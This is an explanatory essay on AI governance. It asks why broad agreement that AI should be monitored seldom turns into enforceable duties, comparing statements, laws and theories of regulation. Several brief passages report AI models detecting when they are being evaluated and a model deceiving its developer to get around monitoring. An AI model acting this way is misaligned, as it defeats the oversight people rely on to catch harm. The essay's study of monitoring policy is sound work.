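# Why agreement that AI should be monitored rarely becomes a requirement someone must meet

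## What separates a call for monitoring from a requirement to monitor

Monitoring an AI system means collecting information about its behaviour, its use or the incidents it causes, before or after release, so that someone can act on it. Researchers, governments, companies and members of the public have asked for it for years. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that people across the field agree monitoring is needed, but that it is still an open question who should monitor what, when, why and how.

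A call for monitoring is any statement that monitoring should happen, even if it leaves all of those questions open. An operational requirement is a duty on a particular person or organisation (the duty-holder), with enough detail that an outsider could tell whether it had been met. *Translation* means turning a call for monitoring into an operational requirement.

The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021, contains a typical call for monitoring. It states that for AI to be trustworthy, it is essential at every stage of a system's life that "AI systems are subject to thorough monitoring by the relevant stakeholders as appropriate". The Recommendation calls this a "requirement", but whether it is one depends on the five-part test: who must act; on what and when; what they must do; who receives the result and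 by what date; and who checks, with what consequence.

UNESCO gives the task to "the relevant stakeholders". Its list of stakeholders elsewhere in the document runs from governments and companies to the media, universities and youth groups, and none of them could tell from the sentence whether they are included. The task covers every AI system through a life cycle that stretches from research through financing and trade to disassembly, so nobody has to start on any particular day. The only description of what they must do is "thorough". In a later, somewhat more specific paragraph, UNESCO asks states and businesses to monitor the algorithms behind decisions, the data, and the people and firms involved, especially in public services, but only by "appropriate measures". Neither paragraph names a recipient, a date or anyone who checks, and member states apply the whole Recommendation on "a voluntary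 basis".

That is no criticism of the drafting. UNESCO was asking states to go home and pass whatever laws they needed, and the test only measures how much work it left to them. A legislature that took up the request might end with something like the following clause, which is invented, along with its numbers and its regulator:

> A provider whose general-purpose model has more than one million monthly users in this country must review a random sample of at least 10,000 conversations each month, from the model's release until its withdrawal, and log every case in which the model helped a user break into a computer system. The provider must send the log to the Digital Safety Office within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The Office must inspect the provider's records once a year and may fine a provider that fails in these duties up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover.

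Each added detail creates work for someone. The provider has to count its users in a way the Office will accept. It has to keep conversations long enough to sample them, which brings in privacy law; one participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked how anyone could review system logs "in a privacy preserving manner". It has to pay people to read 10,000 conversations a month and decide what "helped" means. The Office needs inspectors who can understand the records, and the legislature has to fund them. The details also narrow the requirement. A provider with 900,000 users is exempt, and the clause concerns break-ins, so it doesn't require anyone to monitor for dangerous medical advice. UNESCO's sentence covers both cases but doesn't require anyone to act.

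The user threshold in the clause is a trigger, an event or threshold that makes a duty apply. The clause applies it to a general-purpose model, which is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Legislators can also set the threshold by computing power. California's law on the most advanced models defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, copied in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation).

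When an event triggers a requirement, whether anyone has to act depends on how the event is defined. Frontier developers in California have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares that term with the EU's "serious incident", which requires harm to have already happened and so excludes near misses, events that could have caused reportable harm but didn't. The Californian term includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A deception that harmed nobody could therefore require a report under California's definition but not under the EU's.

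The five-part test builds on *A Grammar of Institutions*, in which the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom sorted statements about conduct into rules, norms and shared strategies according to their parts. Scholars who use the grammar look for the person addressed, a word such as "must", the action, the conditions and an "or else". A statement with everything except the "or else" is a norm. The five-part test keeps most of these parts and adds the recipient and the deadline, since nobody can act on information that reaches nobody. Both schemes are hard to apply because, as *Computational Identification of Regulatory Statements in EU Legislation* (2025) points out, EU legislators often spread these parts over several sentences. A clause that seems incomplete may get its deadline from another article and its fine from a third, so the test has to cover the whole law and any official document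 that completes it.

### What people mean by monitoring

The invented clause covers only one of the activities called monitoring. Another is testing before release, in which developers evaluate a model under controlled conditions. A law about such testing can use the release date as its deadline. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why these tests can't replace observation after release: a model may respond differently to the same input at different times, real users do things that testers did not think of, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated.

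Most writers on the subject now take monitoring to mean watching a system's use after release, which is still very broad. Rao and colleagues divide it into six categories, which range from whether the service stays up across its infrastructure to whether the system promotes human flourishing, and include human factors, security and legal compliance. Tracking server failures and searching for signs of deception both count as monitoring. The EU AI Act's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out what EU law calls post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on a system after it goes on sale or into use.

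Incident reporting means passing on the facts after something has gone wrong or nearly has. It depends on monitoring, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, but automated monitoring doesn't notice everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. Where no law makes companies report, outsiders have to work from news stories and other public sources. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rising count from these sources may mean that the systems do more harm per use, that more people use them, or just that more people report incidents, and the count alone doesn't show which.

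Human supervision of single decisions is usually called human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) observes that people often propose it as a safeguard without specifying what it should involve. The paper's example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient. It distinguishes this from the work of a system designer who watches for declining accuracy over many patients and eventually retrains the model. The two jobs need different people with different data, so a law that requires a radiologist to review each report does not meet a call for someone to monitor the error rate.

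The kind of monitoring people have in mind affects what counts as a success. Two people can both tell a survey that AI needs monitoring when one means laboratory tests and the other means monitoring by hospital staff. A government can then satisfy one of them and announce that it has acted.

### Kinds of text, from open letters to statutes

Calls and requirements come in documents of very different force. In rough ascending order:

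| Kind of text | Who issues it | What follows for someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert statement | The signatories of a letter or report | Nothing |
| Principles | An international body, a government or a company | Criticism, perhaps |
| Voluntary commitment | The company that promises to keep it | Bad publicity |
| Technical standard | A standards body such as ISO | Lost business, where buyers ask for the standard |
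| Official guidance | A regulator or ministry | More trouble showing compliance with the underlying law |
| Regulation | An agency, under powers from a statute | Whatever penalties the statute allows |
| Statute | A legislature | Penalties or court orders, if the statute provides for them |

(The EU uses "regulation" for laws that its Parliament and Council pass, the AI Act among them. Those belong in the bottom row.)

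Governments know whether they are choosing a call or a requirement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, can adopt Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain, or Recommendations, which are not legally binding but which governments are expected to do their best to follow. For AI it chose a Recommendation. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes "operate and monitor" as one phase of a system's life, and says that those who develop or run AI should manage risk in every phase, according to their roles and their ability to act.

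The verb is a first clue to whether a text calls for monitoring or requires it. The OECD wrote "should", as UNESCO did in its paragraph on states and businesses. In the AI Act, according to *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), "shall" mainly marks an obligation and "may" a permission. But the verb alone isn't conclusive, because legislators also use "shall" to set up institutions or define things.

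A text can become more binding without any change to its wording if a more binding text refers to it. Under California's statute, the state may designate federal guidance on incident reporting as an adequate substitute for its own rules. In the version of the statute that AGORA reproduces, a developer that elects to follow the guidance and then falls short of it violates state law. Standards can become binding in the same way, so a document's title page is not enough to show that nobody has to comply with it.

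### Binding and precise are different things

A text's place in the table shows roughly how binding it is, but almost nothing about how precise it is. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) treats obligation and precision as separate dimensions of international rules, and adds a third, delegation, for how far an outside body has authority to interpret and apply them. Its examples cover most of the combinations. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but its commitments were mostly in general language; the Montreal Protocol set precise rules on the same subject two years later. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories made sure that it was not legally binding.

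Whether a text requires monitoring is separate from how precisely it describes the monitoring. Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must have a post-market monitoring system "proportionate" to the technology and its risks. This duty is binding, but a provider can't tell from that word how many records to examine. A technical standard might specify the exact number without obliging anyone to examine any records.

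A vague duty can still be a strong one. A ban on reckless driving is vaguer than a speed limit, but courts still apply it. Abbott and colleagues point to European competition law, which began as fairly general treaty articles and became a detailed body of rules over the years because judges and officials had the authority to develop it. Where nobody has that authority, they argue, the parties the rule is meant to govern usually end up interpreting it themselves. The last part of the test therefore matters more for a loosely worded monitoring duty, since the missing detail is left to the company unless an active regulator supplies it.

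A precise rule is not necessarily strict either. Abbott and colleagues note that if drivers normally go 50 miles per hour, a sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them more than a 55 mile-per-hour limit would.

By this standard, a call for monitoring has fully become a requirement when the texts that authorities have adopted together answer all five questions for the kind of monitoring the call was about. If they answer only three or four, the call has partly become a requirement. The missing answers are worth recording because a law without a deadline needs a different fix from a law without an inspector. Later guidance or court rulings that fill a gap count from the date they appear. A voluntary commitment does not count, however exact, because no law obliges the company to keep it.

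Whether a text requires monitoring is separate from whether anyone obeys it. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that people could use it to ask whether firmer law produces more compliance. The five-part test leaves compliance out too, so a text can pass it and still fail in use. Sometimes the duty-holder does nothing and the regulator never checks. But monitoring can fail even when the provider obeys fully, as the invented clause shows. Suppose a provider's million users each hold ten conversations a month, and the model helps with a break-in once in every 100,000 conversations. That makes 300 cases a quarter. If the provider reads its 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and recognises every case among them, it still has about a 74 per cent chance of finding none and sending the Office an empty log. Human oversight can also fail despite compliance.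 Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. A hospital could appoint a radiologist to check every AI report, allow a few seconds for each, and truthfully tell an inspector that a qualified person had looked at them all.

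## Theories of why people agree on vague wording and fight over details

UNESCO's member states adopted a sentence that leaves monitoring to "the relevant stakeholders". Many of the same governments would probably not have voted for a clause that required a monthly sample of 10,000 conversations and set a fine of 1 per cent of turnover. Political scientists and lawyers have offered several explanations for this difference, which lead to different predictions about which calls for monitoring become requirements.

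### Agreements that leave questions open

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the name "incompletely theorized agreements" to agreements between people who have not settled the deeper questions behind them. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes two kinds. People can agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" while disagreeing about which speech it protects, and constitutions would be hard to write without such phrases. They can also agree on a particular practice while disagreeing about why it is right.

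"AI should be monitored" is so abstract that a civil-liberties group can sign it to mean that someone should watch the companies, and an interior ministry can sign it to mean that someone should watch the users. Their dispute returns as soon as a drafter has to choose between the two. But a bank worried about fraud and a researcher worried about losing control of AI could both support a rule that developers report break-ins by their models within 15 days, without discussing their reasons. It may therefore be easier to agree on one concrete duty than on what monitoring is for, although governments usually start with the principles.

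Stephenson (2006), in *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, lists further reasons why legislators leave gaps: they want to avoid blame for unpopular choices or to be able to do favours for constituents later, and they find it hard to hold a stable majority together or foresee every problem. Experience should fill in details that legislators left out because they couldn't foresee them, but more knowledge won't help if they wanted to avoid blame. In either case, they can't be sure how an agency or court will read what they passed.

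### An example with five signatories

Suppose five parties consider signing a statement on monitoring. Each gets a fixed benefit from signing, such as good publicity or some hope that monitoring will happen, and signs if that benefit outweighs the burden. The first draft says only that someone should monitor AI systems. The drafters then name an actor (every company that releases a model), a method (reading a random sample of users' conversations) and a penalty (a fine, with inspectors whom the ministry must pay).

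| Party | Benefit | Total cost of the bare statement | Cost with an actor | Cost with an actor and a method | Cost with an actor, a method and a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ministry | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Large developer | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Start-up | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Privacy charity | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

All five sign the bare statement that AI should be monitored. The start-up withdraws when the text names companies, because it can't spare the staff. The charity is happy for companies to have duties, but withdraws when the text specifies reading private conversations as the method. The large developer and the ministry both withdraw when a penalty is added. Only the researcher, who would have to do almost nothing, remains. The four that withdrew can all truthfully say that they support monitoring.

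The drafters could win some of them back. If they exempt small companies, the start-up's cost returns to 1. If they ask for reports of known break-ins instead of conversation samples, the charity's cost might also fall to 1. A levy on large developers could pay for the inspectors and lower the ministry's cost to 3. Four of the five would then accept a text with a penalty, though a weaker text, since nobody would be looking for unnoticed break-ins. The large developer would save on readers but pay the levy, so its cost might stay at 9 and it would still refuse. Its refusal would prevent a joint statement, but a legislature could still pass the law.

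Assuming that vague and detailed texts bring the same benefits may make vagueness look better than it is. The researcher might value the full text at 10, because it would produce real data, but refuse to sign a bare statement that lets companies take credit without doing anything.

The penalty also matters only if the parties expect someone to impose it. If the large developer puts the chance of that at one in ten, the penalty adds 0.4 to its expected cost instead of 4, for a total of 5.4, and it signs. The ministry also signs if it does not intend to pay for inspectors.

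### Why binding deals take longer

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, worked out the effect of expected enforcement in a model of two states. The states first bargain over two possible deals. Each prefers a different one and holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and waiting costs them both. Once one gives in, they have to keep the deal going although each could gain for a while by cheating. If either catches the other, cooperation ends for good. A deal holds if, for each state,

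r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, and Δ is the detection lag, the time before the other side notices cheating and responds. The state gains a per year while it cheats undetected, loses c per year without cooperation, and receives z per year under the deal. For illustration, a state with the worse end of a deal might have z = 0.3, c = 0.2, a = 1.5 and r = 0.1. The deal then holds if the detection lag is no more than about three and a half years. If a is 3 instead of 1.5, the limit falls to about 20 months. Better monitoring shortens the lag and so makes more deals possible.

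If neither deal would hold, the states have no reason to bargain seriously, since either can concede everything and then ignore the deal. The model therefore implies that states would agree quickly on a non-binding declaration about AI, and their agreement is poor evidence that they would accept a duty.

If both deals would hold, the states bargain harder, because the winner keeps the better deal for years. When they don't settle at once, the expected delay is

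(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are what the first state would receive per year from its preferred deal and from the other one, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no deal. With x = 0.7, y = 0.3, both costs at 0.2 and r = 0.1, the delay averages four years. If the states care more about the future and r falls to 0.05, it averages eight. Raising one state's cost of waiting to 0.7, with r back at 0.1, cuts it to two years and eight months. A strict default that applies until the parties agree on something better could raise the cost of waiting in this way.

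The states in Fearon's model have no government above them, whereas a legislature can impose a duty on a company without its consent. The model therefore fits treaties, and perhaps deals inside a governing coalition, better than it fits dealings between a regulator and a developer. It also gives a reason for caution about case histories, because governments tend to start serious talks where they think they can solve the problems of monitoring and enforcement. The negotiations on record therefore overrepresent cases where these problems looked solvable.

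### Who pays and who notices

The political scientist James Q. Wilson looked at how policy changes distribute costs and benefits. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students in the late 1970s to study government agencies and test the theory that industries capture their regulators. He set out an alternative in the last chapter of the resulting book.

Wilson used the term entrepreneurial politics for cases where the costs fall on a few parties and the benefits spread over many people, because someone has to take up the cause of a public that isn't organised. Most proposals to monitor frontier developers are of this type. So is clean air, which Melnick describes as a small benefit to each citizen at a heavy cost to relatively few companies. Coglianese notes that voters have little incentive to learn about policy proposals, which makes it hard for them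 to punish politicians who act against their interests.

The politics differ when a rule's beneficiaries are organised too, a situation Wilson called interest-group politics. Publishers, for example, would support a duty to log every case in which a model reproduces copyrighted text. On this theory, a duty to log every case in which a model deceives its user should be harder to enact, because no industry is pressing for it.

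*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes Wilson's scheme as classifying changes in policy, so it also applies to a law that already exists. Weakening a monitoring duty would save a few companies a lot of money, while each member of the public would lose very little. Wilson calls this client politics, which Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* illustrates with spending on rivers and harbours. Such changes meet little organised resistance, so a monitoring duty may be in danger even after it becomes law.

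A scandal can upset these calculations by drawing public attention. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, a Niskanen Center interview, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that scandals can often mobilise people against big business. The record of policy change afterwards is mixed, especially in the United States. Wilson's evidence was also uneven. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book, DeLong found its approach diffuse. Nine authors had written about nine regulatory programmes, and Wilson admitted that the selection was not systematic.

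A legislature that wants monitoring still has to decide who will do it. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Schwartz compared two ways for the US Congress to watch federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the work involved: reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain. Because patrols are expensive, McCubbins and Schwartz considered the preference for alarms sensible, though others had seen it as neglect.

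If the same reasoning applies to companies, legislatures should adopt incident reports, complaint procedures and whistleblower protection before routine inspections. But these "fire alarms" work only if someone notices the problem and reports it. A company that has been hacked usually can't tell whether a chatbot helped the hacker, and the hacker won't report it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* dealt with agencies whose mistakes annoy people who know whom to blame. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent when the subject is more complex than the signals politicians receive about it.

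### The case for vague rules first

A government that doesn't yet know what to measure has a good reason to leave the details for later, so vague wording isn't always evasion. Suppose a legislature had decided in 2021 that monitoring meant counting abusive words in chatbot replies. Developers would have built the counters and filed their reports on time, but the law would not have covered a model that breaks into computers. To change it, legislators would have had to persuade companies that had paid for the counters and officials whose jobs depended on them. Exact thresholds also go out of date. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less computing power can fall below the threshold in California's law until someone changes the number.

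The researcher Wildeford made this case in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, during the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Wildeford cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as a warning, because full reviews under it sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects. The hopeful example is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations and federal regulators later built formal rules on them. A voluntary practice can also gain legal force without a new statute. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a precaution that most developers take can become part of the "reasonable care" that a court expects of the rest.

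Soft rules have later become more precise or binding in international law as well. The ozone treaties moved from general language to precise rules, and states then added a procedure for countries that failed to comply. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was explicitly an aspiration, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 imposed binding obligations and set up modest institutions to apply them. Abbott and colleagues argue that non-binding declarations can prepare for such steps by changing what governments do and what they expect of each other. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) finds that activists, as well as states and firms, often prefer softer arrangements, which is difficult to explain as an attempt to evade obligations.

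Some rules never need to become precise because courts fill in the details, and precision can even be used to weaken a rule. Abbott and colleagues recount that at the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for clear and specific definitions of every crime to limit the court's authority. Similarly, a developer that asks for an exact list of reportable incidents may want clarity, or may want to avoid reporting anything else. Scholars disagree widely about how much discretion a statute should leave, and Ingram and Schneider (1990) conclude in *Improving Implementation Through Framing Smarter Statutes* that the right amount depends on the context. Some legislatures try to combine company discretion with outside checks, as in California's "trust but verify" approach.

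This is a strong case, but its best examples are all successes. The law on whaling stayed about equally firm while its content changed, and governments became less bound when they moved from fixed to floating exchange rates. Abbott and colleagues, who mention both, take no position on whether rules generally harden. Voluntary promises can also be withdrawn. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and dropped the promise in 2025. Wildeford, who also reports that case, doubts that there will be decades to develop rules for AI, as there were for aviation. The usual way of learning from disasters also requires that people survive them. A dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law, but an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to pass a law.

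### Telling a first stage from a dead end

On the day of adoption, a vague text that will harden may look just like one that won't. Matland (1995), in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature*, sorts policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict surrounds them, which gives four types of implementation:

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear text** | Administrative: officials carry it out if they have the resources | Political: the more powerful side decides, but breaches are easy to see |
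| **Ambiguous text** | Experimental: results depend on who takes part, and people can learn from the differences | Symbolic: the strongest local coalition decides what happens |

A vague monitoring duty could plausibly be a first step toward a specific rule if it causes little conflict. Hospitals could try different ways of tracking an AI system's errors, and a regulator could compare the results and write the best method into a rule. If the duty causes a lot of conflict, people resume the fight each time someone tries to fill in the details.

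Ambiguity hides conflict. Hudson, in *Symbolic implementation*, quotes Zahariadis and Exadaktylos, who argue in their work on Greek higher education that ambiguity helps build coalitions because every supporter can declare victory. A unanimous vote for a vague text is therefore weak evidence that people agree, as with the five invented signatories, who were unanimous until the text named somebody.

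Later developments are better evidence of whether a vague agreement is a first stage or a dead end. A first stage should have a body with the authority and staff to write the next version, preferably by a set date. Companies should start to adopt similar practices and publish enough detail for a drafter to copy them. Above all, each new text should answer more of the questions in the five-part test. A second declaration that repeats the first one's request for "appropriate measures" suggests a dead end, however many governments sign it.

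The time a text has stayed vague is a poor guide to whether binding rules will follow. The ozone agreement led to binding rules in two years, but the human rights declaration took eighteen, and an observer in 1960 might reasonably have given up on it. Anyone who defends a vague text as a first stage should therefore name the next step and its date in advance, because otherwise no delay could prove them wrong.

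### Eight candidate features

These theories suggest eight features that should make it more likely that a call for monitoring becomes an operational requirement.

| Candidate feature | Which theory predicts it, and why |
|---|---|
| An identifiable duty-holder | Abbott and colleagues on precision: a clear rule leaves less room for self-serving interpretation |
| Something observable to check | Fearon: faster detection makes a deal enforceable and so worth negotiating |
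| Low cost or few regulated parties | Wilson: a low cost gives opponents less to fight about. McCubbins and Schwartz: patrols are cheaper when there are few places to visit |
| An agency with powers and budget | Abbott and colleagues on delegation: someone can fill the gaps. Matland: even a clear, uncontested policy needs resources |
| Existing practice at leading firms | Wildeford: practice comes first and law follows. Sunstein: people can agree on a practice without agreeing on the reasons |
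| A shocking event | Wilson: it gives an unorganised public a reason to act. McCubbins and Schwartz: it sets off the alarm |
| Weak organised opposition | Wilson: organised companies usually outweigh a scattered public. Matland: less conflict means less resistance to the details |
| A default that applies if details arrive late | Fearon: delay costs more, so holding out pays less |

Naming a duty-holder is also part of the five-part test, so it would be circular to say that laws succeed because they name one. A predictor has to exist before the duty does. An oil tanker, for instance, already has an owner whom a legislature can name, whereas several companies may share responsibility for an AI system built on another firm's model. Likewise, the agency should count as a predictor only if it had its powers and budget before the duty existed.

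Regulating only a few companies makes inspection cheap, but it also concentrates the cost on companies that can easily organise against it. Frontier developers are few and rich, so Wilson's theory would predict strong opposition from them, even though a regulator could visit them all in a month.

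## What counts of principles, statements and legal provisions show

If vague texts get more signatures than detailed ones, a large collection of AI documents should contain many endorsements of oversight and few duties to carry it out. When researchers began counting in 2019, they counted themes, which is a fair way to measure endorsement but a poor way to find duties. A working paper from August 2026 counts individual provisions, which is a better way to find them.

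### Counting themes

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of principles and guidelines, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. They started from web pages that list such documents, added results from Google searches, and followed references until they found nothing new. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 codes, and two researchers then sorted the codes on ethics into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, more than any other principle. Responsibility, which included accountability and liability, appeared in 60.

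Monitoring is not one of the eleven principles, but it appears under some of them as a means of achieving them. Jobin and colleagues cite two documents that propose monitoring for the sake of fairness, two that propose it to prevent harm and one that links it to trust. A longer list of documents on bias combines monitoring with prevention and mitigation, so readers cannot work out from the study what share of documents call for monitoring.

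Jobin and colleagues recorded whom each document addressed. Twenty-seven addressed several groups, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or staff, and 13 named no audience. But addressing a group does not give anyone in it a duty, as UNESCO's long list of stakeholders shows. The documents rarely defined "responsibility", and they variously assigned it to developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry".

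Fewer guidelines mention a theme as it gets closer to work that somebody would have to do. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) counts 17 guidelines that mention accountability and four that mention certification of AI products. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises Hagendorff's results for 22 guidelines, of which 77 per cent covered accountability and 54 per cent covered human oversight, control or auditing. Only one of the 22 included notes on how to apply its principles technically.

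*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviews these early counts and includes a much higher one from *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), which found accountability in 97 per cent of 36 documents. Jobin and colleagues had found responsibility in 71 per cent of theirs the year before. Agreement probably didn't grow that much in a year. Fjeld and colleagues chose different documents and grouped 47 principles into eight themes, and a document qualifies more easily for a broader theme.

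Corrêa and colleagues gathered 200 documents from 37 countries. Each team member read a share of them and coded the publisher, country, year, length and principles, and one person then rechecked everything. Their starting list of principles included accountability and auditability but not monitoring. They added a field for whether a document proposed binding rules or non-binding guidelines, but had none for who must act. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which draws on the same collection, reports that only 18.7 per cent of government documents proposed binding regulation, which helps explain why laws rarely followed.

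### Five statements and the five-part test

A theme count credits a document for mentioning a subject, while the five-part test credits it only for the parts of a duty it contains. The best-known statements on AI score very unevenly on the five-part test.

The Asilomar principles came out of a 2017 conference of AI researchers in California. None of the 23 principles mentions monitoring. The closest is the 22nd, under which systems that improve or copy themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", but it does not specify who should apply them. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union said that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities.

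Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made more definite commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, monitor how close its models were to those thresholds, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which called on the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing development requires monitoring its speed, but the request covered only the tools, and a duty to use them would have to come later. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and outlined legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Under his proposal, frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing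 and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| Statement | Who must act | On what and when | What they must do | Who receives the result, by when | Who checks, with what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar (2017) | No | Partly: self-improving systems | No | No | No |
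| Bletchley (2023) | Partly: frontier developers, "all relevant actors" | Partly: harmful capabilities | Partly: be open about plans | No | No |
| Seoul (2024) | Yes: the signatories | Yes: frontier models, before and after release | Partly: each company sets its own thresholds | Partly: the public gets a framework by February 2025 | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Partly: the US government | Partly: automated AI development | Partly: back work on tools | No | No |
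| Amodei's outline (November 2026) | Yes: frontier developers | Partly: "risky" and "much stronger" need definitions | Yes | Partly: evaluators see the work, but the 60 to 90 days is a wait, not a reporting deadline | Yes: evaluators check, and the government can block training |

The two most detailed texts needed agreement from the fewest parties. Amodei wrote alone, and the sixteen companies at Seoul were in much the same business, while Bletchley needed 29 parties to agree and the open letter had more than a thousand signatories. This is what we would expect from the example with five signatories. But five famous statements are not a representative sample, and the difference in detail may also arise because a company can describe its own procedures more easily than a government can describe someone else's.

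None of the five texts is an operational requirement. The Seoul text is only a voluntary commitment, whether or not the companies kept it. Amodei's outline would come close to being an operational requirement if a legislature adopted it and filled in the definitions.

### Provisions in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty "middle powers": the European Union and nineteen countries, from Japan to Kenya, that host no frontier developer. In June and July 2026, five researchers went through laws, official guidance, national strategies and pending bills, and made one record for each relevant section. They coded who bears the duty, how firm the wording is and whether the text is legally binding. A language model proposed most of the codings, and the researchers checked each one against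 the original text.

The team collected 382 provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing for an area, to distinguish countries that have no rule from countries nobody examined.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, according to the abstract (the conclusion gives fifteen). Chile meets that threshold with only a single bill, which has been before its legislature since 2024. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil hold more than half of those 85, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own. A provision's wording doesn't reliably show whether it is binding, since most of the 94 provisions worded as "must" requirements are outside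 binding law.

The gap between activity and obligation is widest for evaluation. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law. Four of those six require an evaluation, and two of the four apply to the model's developer: one in the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework law. The abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires model developers to evaluate, which seems inconsistent with the Korean entry, so the correct count is either one or two. In 90 of the 136 provisions, the evaluator may be the party being evaluated, and most provisions that call for safety tests don't define what counts as failing.

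Governments have set up bodies to evaluate AI faster than they have required anyone to submit to evaluation. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but only the EU's AI Office has powers to act on what it finds. One of the candidate features is an agency with both powers and a budget. A country can have the agency and the budget for years without the powers, so a study that checks only whether an agency exists would wrongly credit the country with this feature.

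The third area bears most directly on monitoring. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent of which specify no way to detect a breach. Among the rest, over half leave the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 per cent, about eight provisions, name somebody else to do it. Outright bans are less likely than conditional ones to specify a means of detection, and 27 of the 39 specify none. Schwab and colleagues' explanation is that outright bans tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or pressure on reputations.

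A prohibition can work without naming a means of detection if people are likely to notice violations and report them. A law against murder doesn't say who should look for bodies, but it works because people notice when someone is missing. This is the fire-alarm system that McCubbins and Schwartz described. A ban on generating sexual images of a real person can work in a similar way, since the victim may well find out and complain. A ban on models that could help build a weapon can't, because nobody is harmed until it is too late. Twenty-four prohibitions are of this second kind, restricting what a system can do, while 90 restrict how people use it. Three-fifths of the 24 name no means of detection.

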